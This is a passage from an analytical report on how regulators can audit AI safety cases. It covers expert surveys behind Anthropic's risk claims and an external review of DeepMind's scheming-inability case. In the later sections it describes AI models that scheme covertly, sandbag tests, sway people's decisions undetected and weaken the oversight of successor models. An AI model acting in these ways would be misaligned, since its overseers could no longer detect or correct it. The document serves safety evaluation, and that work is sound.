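7. Record the dissent. The safety case should include the first and final estimates, and the reasons of anyone who still disagrees.

Suppose four experts first answer 1, 2, 2 and 25. The fourth explains that the manuals for this control system are online and that the model can read them. Two of the others raise their answers to 10, and one stays at 2. The reviewer can now have someone test whether the model makes sense of the manuals, which is more useful than an average of the answers. If the most senior expert had opened the meeting by saying "two at most", the manuals might never have come up.

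All this takes days rather than months. A developer that had time to ask for opinions had time to ask for them properly.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

A reviewer using this procedure still has to decide which expert to believe. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The person running the exercise knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

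For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true values in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. With $N$ questions, Cooke measures the mismatch as

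$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of true values that fell in interval $i$, and $p_i$ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, which comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. It is close to 1 for a good match and close to 0 for a bad one.

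An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrow compared with the spread of plausible values. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff, often 0.05, get no weight.

In this invented example, three experts answer 20 test questions, so the ideal counts would be 1, 9, 9 and 1.

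| Expert | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 92% |
| Ben | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.4 | 0.0003 | 0 (below the cutoff) |
| Cleo | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 8% |

Half the true values fell outside Ben's ranges when only a tenth should have, although his narrow ranges make him sound the best informed of the three. Cleo's ranges were so wide that no true value fell outside them. Suppose the three then estimate the chance that, with a model's help, more than a tenth of non-experts would successfully attack the replica substation. Ana says 30%, Ben 2% and Cleo 10%. The plain average is 14%, while the average using Cooke's weights is 28%. If the reviewer had set the limit at 20%, whether the safety case passed would depend on which average the reviewer used.

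The objection to Cooke's method is that equal weights often do about as well. An expert can do well on twenty questions by luck, so the real test is to set the weights using some of the questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, did this in 2008 with earlier studies and found no clear advantage for Cooke's weights. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke himself analysed 33 later studies and reported that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of them on a measure that combines calibration with information. Equal weights were better calibrated on the held-out questions, so the advantage of Cooke's weights came from their narrower ranges.

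A further problem for AI risk is choosing questions for the test, because nobody has 20 questions about AI catastrophes with known answers. A developer could instead ask its experts to predict the results of evaluations before running them, or the outcome of a trial before it is published. These questions are only a stand-in, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on its nearer-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

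A reviewer probably shouldn't read much into the difference between calibration scores of 0.97 and 0.24. The method is more useful for identifying someone like Ben. A developer can also report the result under both sets of weights. If the two results lead to different decisions, the expert evidence hasn't settled the question.

### The survey behind a "very low" risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research at "very low". The fear is that AI systems could do research so fast that they upset the balance of power between countries or help AI escape human control. Anthropic argued that if Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, can't replace even an entry-level researcher at the company, it can't automate research as a whole.

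Anthropic would once have supported this claim with test results, but the system card released with Opus 4.6 reports that the model had saturated most of the tests. The model scored slightly above 0.6 on one suite of small research tasks, and Anthropic had planned to rule out the danger only for scores below 0.6. On another task, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold improvement. The claim therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

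The crucial question was whether the model could, more likely than not, serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted those five. It had reason to, since several had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or were more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The *Risk Report* then gave the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

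METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026 under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. METR had access to the survey questions and to summaries of the follow-up conversations. Its most serious complaint about the survey was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%.

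METR also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR treated this as a significant fault. It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR also thought that the survey's framing could nudge people towards playing down the model, though it rated this a minor issue. The title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's next level of safeguards, and the opening line told staff that their answers were a main input to deciding whether the model had reached it. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR had the same concern about the follow-up conversations, and also rated it minor. It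 had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but an employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

The follow-ups were also flawed in a way that would have remained even if everybody had felt free to speak, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. If one of the eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. A check like this can lower the number of yes answers but can't raise it.

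Anthropic also had not set a threshold beforehand. It said only that it would expect many yes answers about a model that could do the job, so it is unclear whether five out of 16 counts as many.

### What 0 out of 16 can show

If none of a random sample of 16 staff had answered yes, Anthropic could solve $(1-p)^{16} = 0.05$, as for a run of tests without failures, and say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 17% of its technical staff would answer yes. In the first answers, 5 of the 16 said yes, which suggests a share between 11% and 59%.

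Neither figure is the probability that the model can replace a researcher. Even if Anthropic had surveyed every employee and they had all said no, the model might still be able to do the job. And if all 16 respondents had put the chance at 45%, each would have answered no, and the result would still have been 0 out of 16.

Colleagues who use the same tools can easily make the same mistake. The 427-fold improvement came from an experimental set-up, and Anthropic got 190-fold with its standard one. Staff who had only used the standard tools would have tended to underestimate the model, and asking more of them wouldn't have corrected the error. Staff also disagreed widely about things they had experienced directly, with estimates of how much the model raised their productivity running from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread must come from differences between jobs, but METR was already sceptical,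 from its own trials, that people give calibrated answers to such questions.

The survey also seems to fall short of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting expert judgement. The researchers surveyed knew a lot about which tasks the model got wrong, but none of them had seen a model replace a colleague, or had made this prediction before and learned whether it was right.

### A correct conclusion with inadequate evidence

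METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if that had been its only evidence. It agreed mostly because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

This distinction matters for regulators because much of that evidence didn't exist in February. A regulator deciding then would have had a survey, some saturated tests and Anthropic's early attempts to track the pace of progress. It should have sent the case back, even though the conclusion later held up.

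The argument also had gaps that better survey answers wouldn't have filled. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously without fully replacing researchers, for instance if it did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

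Anthropic was fairly candid about much of this in the system card, where it called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and described the margin to the threshold as unclear. As a precaution, it prepared a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. That was a sensible response to weak expert evidence. But someone who read only "none of the participants" and "very low" in the *Risk Report* would have got a much firmer impression.

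### Redesigning the survey

METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, a fuller account of how long each of them had used the model, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. With these changes, the main question might read:

> Suppose our engineers spend the next three months building the best tools they can for this model. How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the model could then do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher on your team for a month, with no more supervision than a new employee gets?

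Percentages would show much more than ticked boxes. Suppose 12 people answer 2%, three answer 15% and one answers 40%. All 16 would have ticked "unlikely" in the original survey. From the percentages, the reviewer can see that the median is 2% and the mean is about 7%, and can ask the person who answered 40% what they know.

Anthropic should also pilot the question on a few people first. If 30% of respondents would misread it, a pilot with five people has an 83% chance of including at least one who does. After the survey, an interviewer who hasn't seen the answers should talk to all the respondents, or a random sample of them, and the safety case should report the answers from before and after the interviews.

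Choosing the respondents is harder. Anthropic noted that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while light users may not know what the model can do. This time it deliberately included people from a wider range of roles. A larger survey could report heavy and light users' answers separately and include some outsiders who gain nothing from the release.

Before answering the survey, each respondent could predict whether the model will finish each of 20 real tasks from the work of entry-level researchers. The company would then run the tasks. These would serve as the test questions for Cooke's method, but the results might well be more useful than the respondents' scores, because they are direct evidence of whether the model can do the job. Anthropic already had similar evidence from looking at how its staff used Opus 4.6, which had failed a significant number of real research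 tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. A safety case built around those failures, with the survey as support, would have been considerably stronger.

In Anthropic's next survey, about Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its tools, according to the post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. Anthropic reported these answers unchanged but suspected that clarification would lower the numbers. It may have been right, but clarification could also have changed some of the other 13 answers.

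By September 2026, Anthropic was relying on different arguments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 argues that AI hasn't caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress, and that the model isn't close to substituting for the company's researchers, especially senior ones. METR also tested the model, and its findings were consistent with this. The argument about pace partly answers METR's objection that AI could speed up research without automating all of it.

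### When only a few people can judge

A company can survey more programmers if 16 isn't enough. Experts on chemical and biological weapons are much scarcer, and Anthropic relied on a handful of them to decide whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed its higher threshold for such weapons. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

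Experts worked with a version of the model without its usual safeguards and rated its helpfulness from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search. The biologists' median score was 2, and no expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

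Three chemists are too few for the absence of a 4 to show much. Even if 63% of all qualified chemists would have given a 4, there would still be a 5% chance that none of three picked at random would. Their disagreement is more worrying than the small sample, because 0 and 3 are almost at opposite ends of the scale. The third chemist, who gave the 0, may have asked for harder things, been worse at getting answers out of the model, or spotted errors that the other two missed. If the errors are real, the model is less dangerous than the other two believed. If the chemist used the model badly, the 0 isn't evidence of what a skilled team could do.

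Averaging the three scores to 2 would hide all this. The developer should instead ask the chemists to score each other's transcripts without knowing whose they are, and then to discuss the differences. That would take three people a few days.

Some other evidence pointed towards danger. Anthropic describes an exercise in which biologists, some specialists and some generalists, were each paired with an expert in using language models and planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, though specialists were still better at spotting small technical problems. The exercise had only five teams and tested protecting a crop rather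 than building a weapon. But the threshold is about replacing scarce expertise, so a reviewer should ask Anthropic how it weighed this result against the experts' scores.

Anthropic's determination also drew on specific weaknesses in the model, which rarely came up with new ideas, gave dose and yield figures that turned out to be guesses, and made mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch. These findings deserve more weight than the scores because other people can check them. A second group of experts could look for the same mistakes in the transcripts, and Anthropic could test whether the mistakes persist when a team has more time or better tools.

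Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, acknowledged some uncertainty, and kept the expanded biology safeguards it had applied to the previous model. Keeping the safeguards makes the case for release less dependent on a few people's scores. A regulator could reasonably accept such thin expert evidence for a release that keeps the safeguards, but not for one that removes them.

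## Auditing the argument step by step

A safety case can fail even if an expert answers every question correctly, because the developer may use those answers to support a claim that doesn't follow from them. After deciding which judgements to trust, the reviewer still has to check how the developer combined them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) audits step by step a safety case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. The procedure below draws mostly on that review.

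| Step | What to ask for | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and scope | The decision the case supports and the kinds of harm it covers | The top-level claim covers more than the argument does |
| 2. Definition of the harm | A threshold in deaths, injuries or money, with reasons | Two readers could disagree about whether a given accident counts |
| 3. System and setting | A list of the parts, including tools, monitors and people, and of who will use the system for what | The developer tested one part and makes a claim about the whole |
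| 4. Period of validity | An end date, and the changes that would end the case sooner | The developer can improve the abilities the model supposedly lacks without reopening the case |
| 5. Routes to harm | The developer's list, which the reviewer opens only after writing their own | The case ignores a plausible route on the reviewer's list |
| 6. Criticality | An assessment of severity, exposure and control, and the rigour these call for | The developer chose the level of rigour to suit the evidence it had |
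| 7. Logical validity | The argument, laid out claim by claim | The premises could all be true and the conclusion false |
| 8. Warrants | A reason for each step | The reason is a bare assertion, or a citation that supports something weaker |
| 9. Fit between evidence and claim | An account of what else could explain the results | The results would be nearly as likely if the claim were false |
| 10. Defeaters | Every known doubt, with an answer or an openly accepted risk | The developer lists its limitations and moves on |
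| 11. Counter-case | A reply to the reviewer's best argument that the system isn't shown to be safe | The reply repeats the original case |

The early steps take little effort, and if a safety case fails one of them, the later steps are often pointless. Barrett's team had little contact with DeepMind, so it filled many of the gaps itself and carried on. With closer contact, it could have quickly rejected the case over problems it found very early and asked for the missing information. Regulators usually have that contact and should use it to send flawed cases back early.

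DeepMind's argument has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model would need two capabilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the best humans, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own situation and the ability to use it. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these capabilities. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own reasoning about threats, and the second with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues considered the case more explicit about its structure and weaknesses than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. This made it easier to criticise, and a regulator should take care not to punish developers for being explicit.

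### Settling what the case is about

It was unclear whether anyone had used the safety case to make a decision. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited it, but the company's safety framework later described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The review team identified 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. A research paper can reasonably leave gaps that would be unacceptable in a case for deployment, so a regulator should have the developer state the safety case's purpose in writing.

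The top-level claim was also too broad. Taken literally, it means that the model couldn't cause severe harm by any route, including by helping a criminal, but the argument covers only scheming. The paper's abstract uses the words "almost certainly incapable", while the diagram of the argument uses "could not". Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the cause. The broad claim therefore depends heavily on that assumption.

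DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" in the paper. In another paper it had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Society hasn't set one, so the reviewers had to set their own, drawing on New York's RAISE Act and a British government risk scale. They counted a single incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion of losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

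A threshold can also hide problems that start small. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a flaw in a model's goals becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. It makes more sense to treat the flaw as a hazard from the start and use the threshold to decide how much evidence to demand.

The description of the system had a similar gap. DeepMind mostly tested the language model by itself. In use, a model usually runs inside other software that gives it tools, stores its memory and breaks its work into steps, while monitors and people watch the results. The reviewers divided this arrangement into 11 components and found that DeepMind's tests covered one. A model that knows little about its situation may learn a lot from the instructions and files the other software supplies.

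The setting was "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The paper didn't specify which teams would use the model or who would oversee them. Without knowing this, a regulator can't judge how much damage a failure could do.

DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. But developers want models that plan creatively and understand what other people know, and both abilities also make a model better at deceiving people. So DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities the model had to lack for its case to hold. It should have said which test results would end the case early. The outside review appeared 11 months after the case, long after the four months had passed.

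### Routes to harm and how much they matter

Reviewers should write down how the system could cause severe harm before they see the developer's list, because it's hard to think of a missing item after reading a plausible list. Barrett and colleagues recommend this but didn't fully follow their own advice, since everyone on the team had read DeepMind's paper before the brainstorming began.

They still found routes that required neither stealth nor situational awareness. An engineer might give a coding agent too much access, and a colleague might approve a faulty change that brings down a cloud service. Staff might rely on AI so heavily that nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a fault. Either could happen with a model that had no hidden goals. Another route began with a test environment failing to contain an agent, which happened at OpenAI three months later.

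A route missing from the developer's case isn't always a fault. DeepMind could reply that accidents belong in a separate safety case. This would be a fair answer if the separate case existed and the top-level claim were narrower.

The reviewers then assessed criticality, which DeepMind hadn't done. They rated it high because the harms were severe, the model might work on products with billions of users, and scheming is hard to notice and so hard to control. In aviation or car-making, a similar combination would trigger the strictest requirements. The high rating depends partly on reading "internal deployment" as covering all of Google, although the reviewers thought exposure would be substantial even within DeepMind.

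When nobody can estimate likelihood well, ONR decides how rigorous the demonstration must be based on the hazard. An AI regulator could reasonably do the same, even if a developer objects that such a rating ignores how unlikely scheming is.

### Checking the logic

Let $H$ mean that the model can cause severe harm, $S$ that it has top human-level stealth, and $A$ that it has basic situational awareness. DeepMind's argument is then

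$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A, \qquad \text{therefore } \lnot H$$

The argument is that severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, so it can't cause severe harm. The argument is valid because if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

The argument fails if its first premise is wrong. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that a stealthy model with no situational awareness could get the information it needs from its instructions, and that a model with awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax oversight. If either ability can be enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both, and the reviewers recommended that it argue this instead.

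The difference can be large. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and, independently, 90% sure that it lacks awareness. The chance that the model has both is 1%, but the chance that it has at least one is 19%.

Software can check an argument written in formal logic, but Graydon (2015) considered it unclear whether formalising safety arguments improves them or is worthwhile, partly because fewer people could then read them. In DeepMind's case, a program would have confirmed that the three lines above are valid but missed the problems in the premises.

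### A premise about human oversight

DeepMind's claim that a model would need exceptional stealth depends on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind reasoned that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans.

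The diagram labels the evidence for this claim as "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph, which they described as "an intuitive analogy". DeepMind did at least state its reasoning, so the analogy is more than an impression, and outsiders could work out its assumptions. It assumes that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by humans, that companies watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees, and that AI resembles humans in the ways that matter for oversight. However, AI can work much faster than humans and produce more than anyone can check.

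The reviewers found two counterexamples to the first assumption. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got through the ordinary controls without exceptional stealth.

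Knight Capital's loss, however, wasn't severe by the reviewers' own definition, because it was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. The loss from the CrowdStrike outage met that threshold. DeepMind might still reply that the outage didn't significantly harm humanity, and nobody can settle the matter without a definition of significant harm. The reviewer should therefore insist on that definition before looking for counterexamples.

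Both disasters were accidents, and DeepMind's argument is about deliberate sabotage, but they still largely count against it. If a careless employee can get a disastrous change approved, a malicious one could submit the same change and call it a mistake. DeepMind could make the weaker claim that supervised humans *rarely* cause severe harm, which is surely true. But it would then need to estimate how rarely, and to allow for an AI that makes thousands of changes a day.

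The warrant for the other ability had a different fault. DeepMind cited two sources for an "expert consensus" that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers found that these sources support a weaker claim. One describes how a model might use situational awareness to deceive its overseers, but doesn't establish how much it would need. The other also discusses alignment failures that require no situational awareness. A regulator's staff can check whether each source supports the sentence that cites it, even without access to the model.

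### Comparing the evidence with the claim

Barrett and colleagues weighed the evidence for each claim by Bloomfield and Rushby's method, using a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would require | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
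| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| Current models fail the situational-awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

So the evidence gives moderate support to the narrow claims about test results, but weak support to the claims the safety case needs, which are about what the model could do in deployment.

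The number of tests made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers thought the eleven amounted to about three distinct tests. A model might also fail them because it gives up easily or handles tools badly, weaknesses that better software around it could fix. Most tests lasted only one session, so they couldn't detect awareness that builds up over several.

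Only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim much support, because they required the model to conceal what it was doing. Results on the other three depended heavily on other skills, such as planning or persuasion. DeepMind warned that its human baselines were few and noisy. It also acknowledged that a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, but the reviewers found no argument that this hadn't happened.

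These ratings are judgements made by two members of the team. Barrett and colleagues chose not to publish point estimates because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and much of the evidence overlapped. They found the exercise useful for making people examine the evidence from different angles, but said its outputs "were not directly useful".

The paper seems to rate the same evidence in two ways. In one appendix, two of the stealth tests count as weak evidence about stealth, because several other explanations fit the results about as well. In another, the same two tests count as weak evidence *against* DeepMind's claim. The difference is small and wouldn't change the verdict, but it shows that a regulator should ask reviewers to justify their ratings, just as it asks the developer to justify its claims.

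### Looking for defeaters

Two reviewers went through the argument claim by claim, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. They identified 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted 10 of them, including that people might trust AI enough to review its code less carefully, and that commercial pressure might weaken oversight.

DeepMind was honest to publish these doubts, but it didn't estimate the risk from them or explain why that risk was acceptable. It only expected the case to hold for the near future. A doubt the developer lists but doesn't assess remains an open defeater, and the reviewer should ask who accepted the risk and why.

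Reviewers can also work from lists of common faults. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters from practice. An older paper, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), sorts 33 fallacies into eight categories for engineers without training in logic. The team had first looked for fallacies in three real safety cases, and some of what they found also appears in AI safety cases.

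One safety case concerned a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. It claimed there was enough direct evidence that the training designed for flight crews was valid, and gave four supporting points. Three of these were only that someone had specified various parts of the training. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it cites how thoroughly it has documented its monitoring as evidence that the monitoring works.

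Another case rested on the argument that European airspace as a whole was safe because each region was safe. It left out the handover of aircraft from controllers in one region to controllers in the next. Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition. A developer makes the same mistake if it tests the model, its tools and its monitor separately and then declares the combination safe.

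In AI, regulators should watch most closely for the fallacy of arguing from ignorance, where the developer treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Greenwell and colleagues make an exception for a developer that has searched thoroughly enough for counter-evidence and found none. AISI takes a similar view of a red team's failure to break a system.

The third safety case was meant to show that a layer of Swiss clay would be stable enough to store radioactive waste safely for at least ten million years. That can't be tested directly, yet both reviewers found this case the most convincing of the three, so a shortage of direct evidence doesn't excuse a developer for arguing badly. The case contained several separate arguments, some based on comparisons with natural radioactivity. The reviewers agreed on only two faults, one of which was that the case described its assumptions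 as pessimistic without showing that they were.

The list omits two problems that regulators should keep in mind. Greenwell and colleagues left out deliberate deception because they assumed that safety arguments don't contain any, and wishful thinking because they thought it very unlikely that anyone would openly argue that a claim is true because they want it to be. But a developer with a launch date may reason this way without writing it down.

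### Building a counter-case

A list of 20 defeaters doesn't show which ones matter, so the reviewer next assembles the most serious into a counter-case, a structured argument that the developer hasn't shown the system to be safe. The counter-case doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous. Barrett and colleagues built three counter-cases.

The reviewers' first counterargument is that DeepMind's tests can't show that the model lacks the two abilities. They give six reasons, including possible sandbagging, the narrowness of the tests and the near-total reliance on one kind of evidence. They think any one of these, if strong enough, would undermine DeepMind's claim.

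Second, the case relies on human oversight without describing it. The paper doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could switch the model off. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time. If AI also helps write the monitoring software, a fault in one model could weaken the oversight of the next.

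The third is that testing the product isn't enough. Developers keep changing their models between major releases, and without strict control of those changes, results for one version don't apply to the next. Test results also don't show whether the company would maintain its oversight under commercial pressure.

Some of these objections are specific to DeepMind's case. The company could write more varied tests of situational awareness and describe its oversight, and a regulator could send the case back until it did. Other objections would apply to any frontier model. The first counter-case, for example, includes the familiar argument that testing alone can't demonstrate extremely low failure rates. That argument applies equally to harmless and dangerous models, so it doesn't help a regulator tell them apart. If only general objections remain, the regulator has to decide whether to allow any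 frontier model on this kind of evidence. It should announce that decision as a policy, not as a finding about one developer.

Some AI researchers have suggested a related idea, that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, but it has a poor reputation among safety engineers. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases, and that the British defence ministry and others considered and rejected them. Counter-cases seem less vulnerable to this objection because they respond to a safety case rather than replace it. A regulator should still not demand a second full-length document when a few pages on the weakest premise would do.

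### When the argument comes too late

An audit can improve a safety case without making the system safer. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise, confirming what everyone had already decided. Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, worry that frontier AI will end up with paper safety, because developers tend to write the argument after the model is finished.

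In the recommended practice, engineers list the hazards and try to eliminate each one. If they can't, they make it less likely or less severe. Someone responsible for the system then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The safety case records all this from the start of development until the system is retired.

They sketch how this might work for a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. The model learns this from its training data, which is too large to filter completely. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds another layer of training against harmful answers. Training a model on human approval can make it more likely to flatter users, and someone has to decide whether to accept this new risk.

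A reviewer can test for paper safety by asking for the developer's hazard log, with dated entries, and an example of a decision that changed because of it. If the first entry is from the week before release, or no decision changed because of the log, the developer probably wrote the case to justify a decision it had already made. DeepMind's paper listed three threats, but Barrett and colleagues found no structured record of causes, consequences and severity, and no argument that the list was complete.

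The York critique convincingly identifies what is missing, but it's less clear how much a record of careful development would prove about an AI model. An aircraft engineer can usually predict what a thicker wing spar will do far better than anyone can predict the effects of a change in training. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from older industries to struggle with frontier AI. A good development record is therefore a reason to trust the developer's testing more, but it doesn't replace that testing.

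In their critique, Feakins and colleagues also respond to Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing a safety case distorts a developer's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. This is true of a good safety case, though Greenblatt may be right about many of the ones developers actually write.

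### Whether audits find real faults

Six people worked on the DeepMind review for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. Some of them had not worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had none of its internal documents, so some of what they called missing may exist inside the company. They also judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although it may have been a research exercise.

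The reviewers set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy. This is a recognised way to counter the developer's bias, but people who look for faults nearly always find some. The 20 defeaters they found would be stronger evidence against DeepMind's case if they had also examined a sound case and found only a few. Some of the faults were breaches of the rules of a particular notation, and one reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped devise the assurance method they applied. None of this makes the main findings wrong, and anyone can check, for example, that the paper leaves severe harm undefined. But the review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

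Much of what the team found was apparent on a first reading, at least when members combined their notes. Members with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more. The structured steps helped the team turn vague doubts into specific ones, but when it returned to its first notes at the end, it found several points it hadn't developed, including that a model might partially have an ability. A regulator should keep its notes from the first reading and check them again before it finishes.

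Reviewers also miss a lot and disagree with each other. In the airspace case that Greenwell and colleagues examined, one reviewer found 10 fallacies and the other found 8, but only 4 of these were the same. This overlap allows a rough estimate of what both missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. The second reviewer spotted 4 of the first reviewer's 10, or 40%. If the second reviewer also spotted 40% of all the fallacies in the case, the total was

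$$\frac{10 \times 8}{4} = 20$$

The two found 14 between them, so they missed about 6. The true number missed is probably higher, because the method assumes that every fault is equally easy to spot, and obvious faults increase the overlap between the reviewers' lists. Barrett's team couldn't make such an estimate from its search for defeaters, because each of the two reviewers started on a different branch. A regulator with enough staff could have two people audit the most important branch separately and compare their lists.

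Reviewers can also raise false alarms. One of the three faults a reviewer reported in the Swiss case turned out to be sound reasoning. The study covered only the form of the arguments, so it doesn't show whether the faults made any of the systems less safe.

The broadest evidence comes from NASA's research on assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. The survey *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart and Knight, 2015) describes 12 examples and reviews evaluation methods. *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017) uses case studies and expert interviews to examine common claims about the benefits of assurance cases.

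*When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (Winstead, 2025) reports that the claim that assurance cases succeed where they are suitable was well founded, both historically and by expert consensus. The claim that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone was easy to substantiate. They also organise information better, but the rigour they often need can make them harder to read. They may offer a more efficient route to certification once an organisation has experience with them.

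These findings are encouraging but inconclusive. "Successful where suitable" is hard to disprove, since anyone can explain a failure by saying that a safety case wasn't suitable there. The experts' agreement also deserves some caution, because people who work on safety cases seldom find out what would have happened without one. And a safety case can help organise engineering work even if its reviewers miss most of its faults.

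Critics have raised similar doubts for years. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias and a lack of guidance on building effective arguments among the main complaints about assurance cases. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) note that people review safety arguments by hand and that the expertise is expensive, so regulators will be tempted to do fewer or shallower audits.

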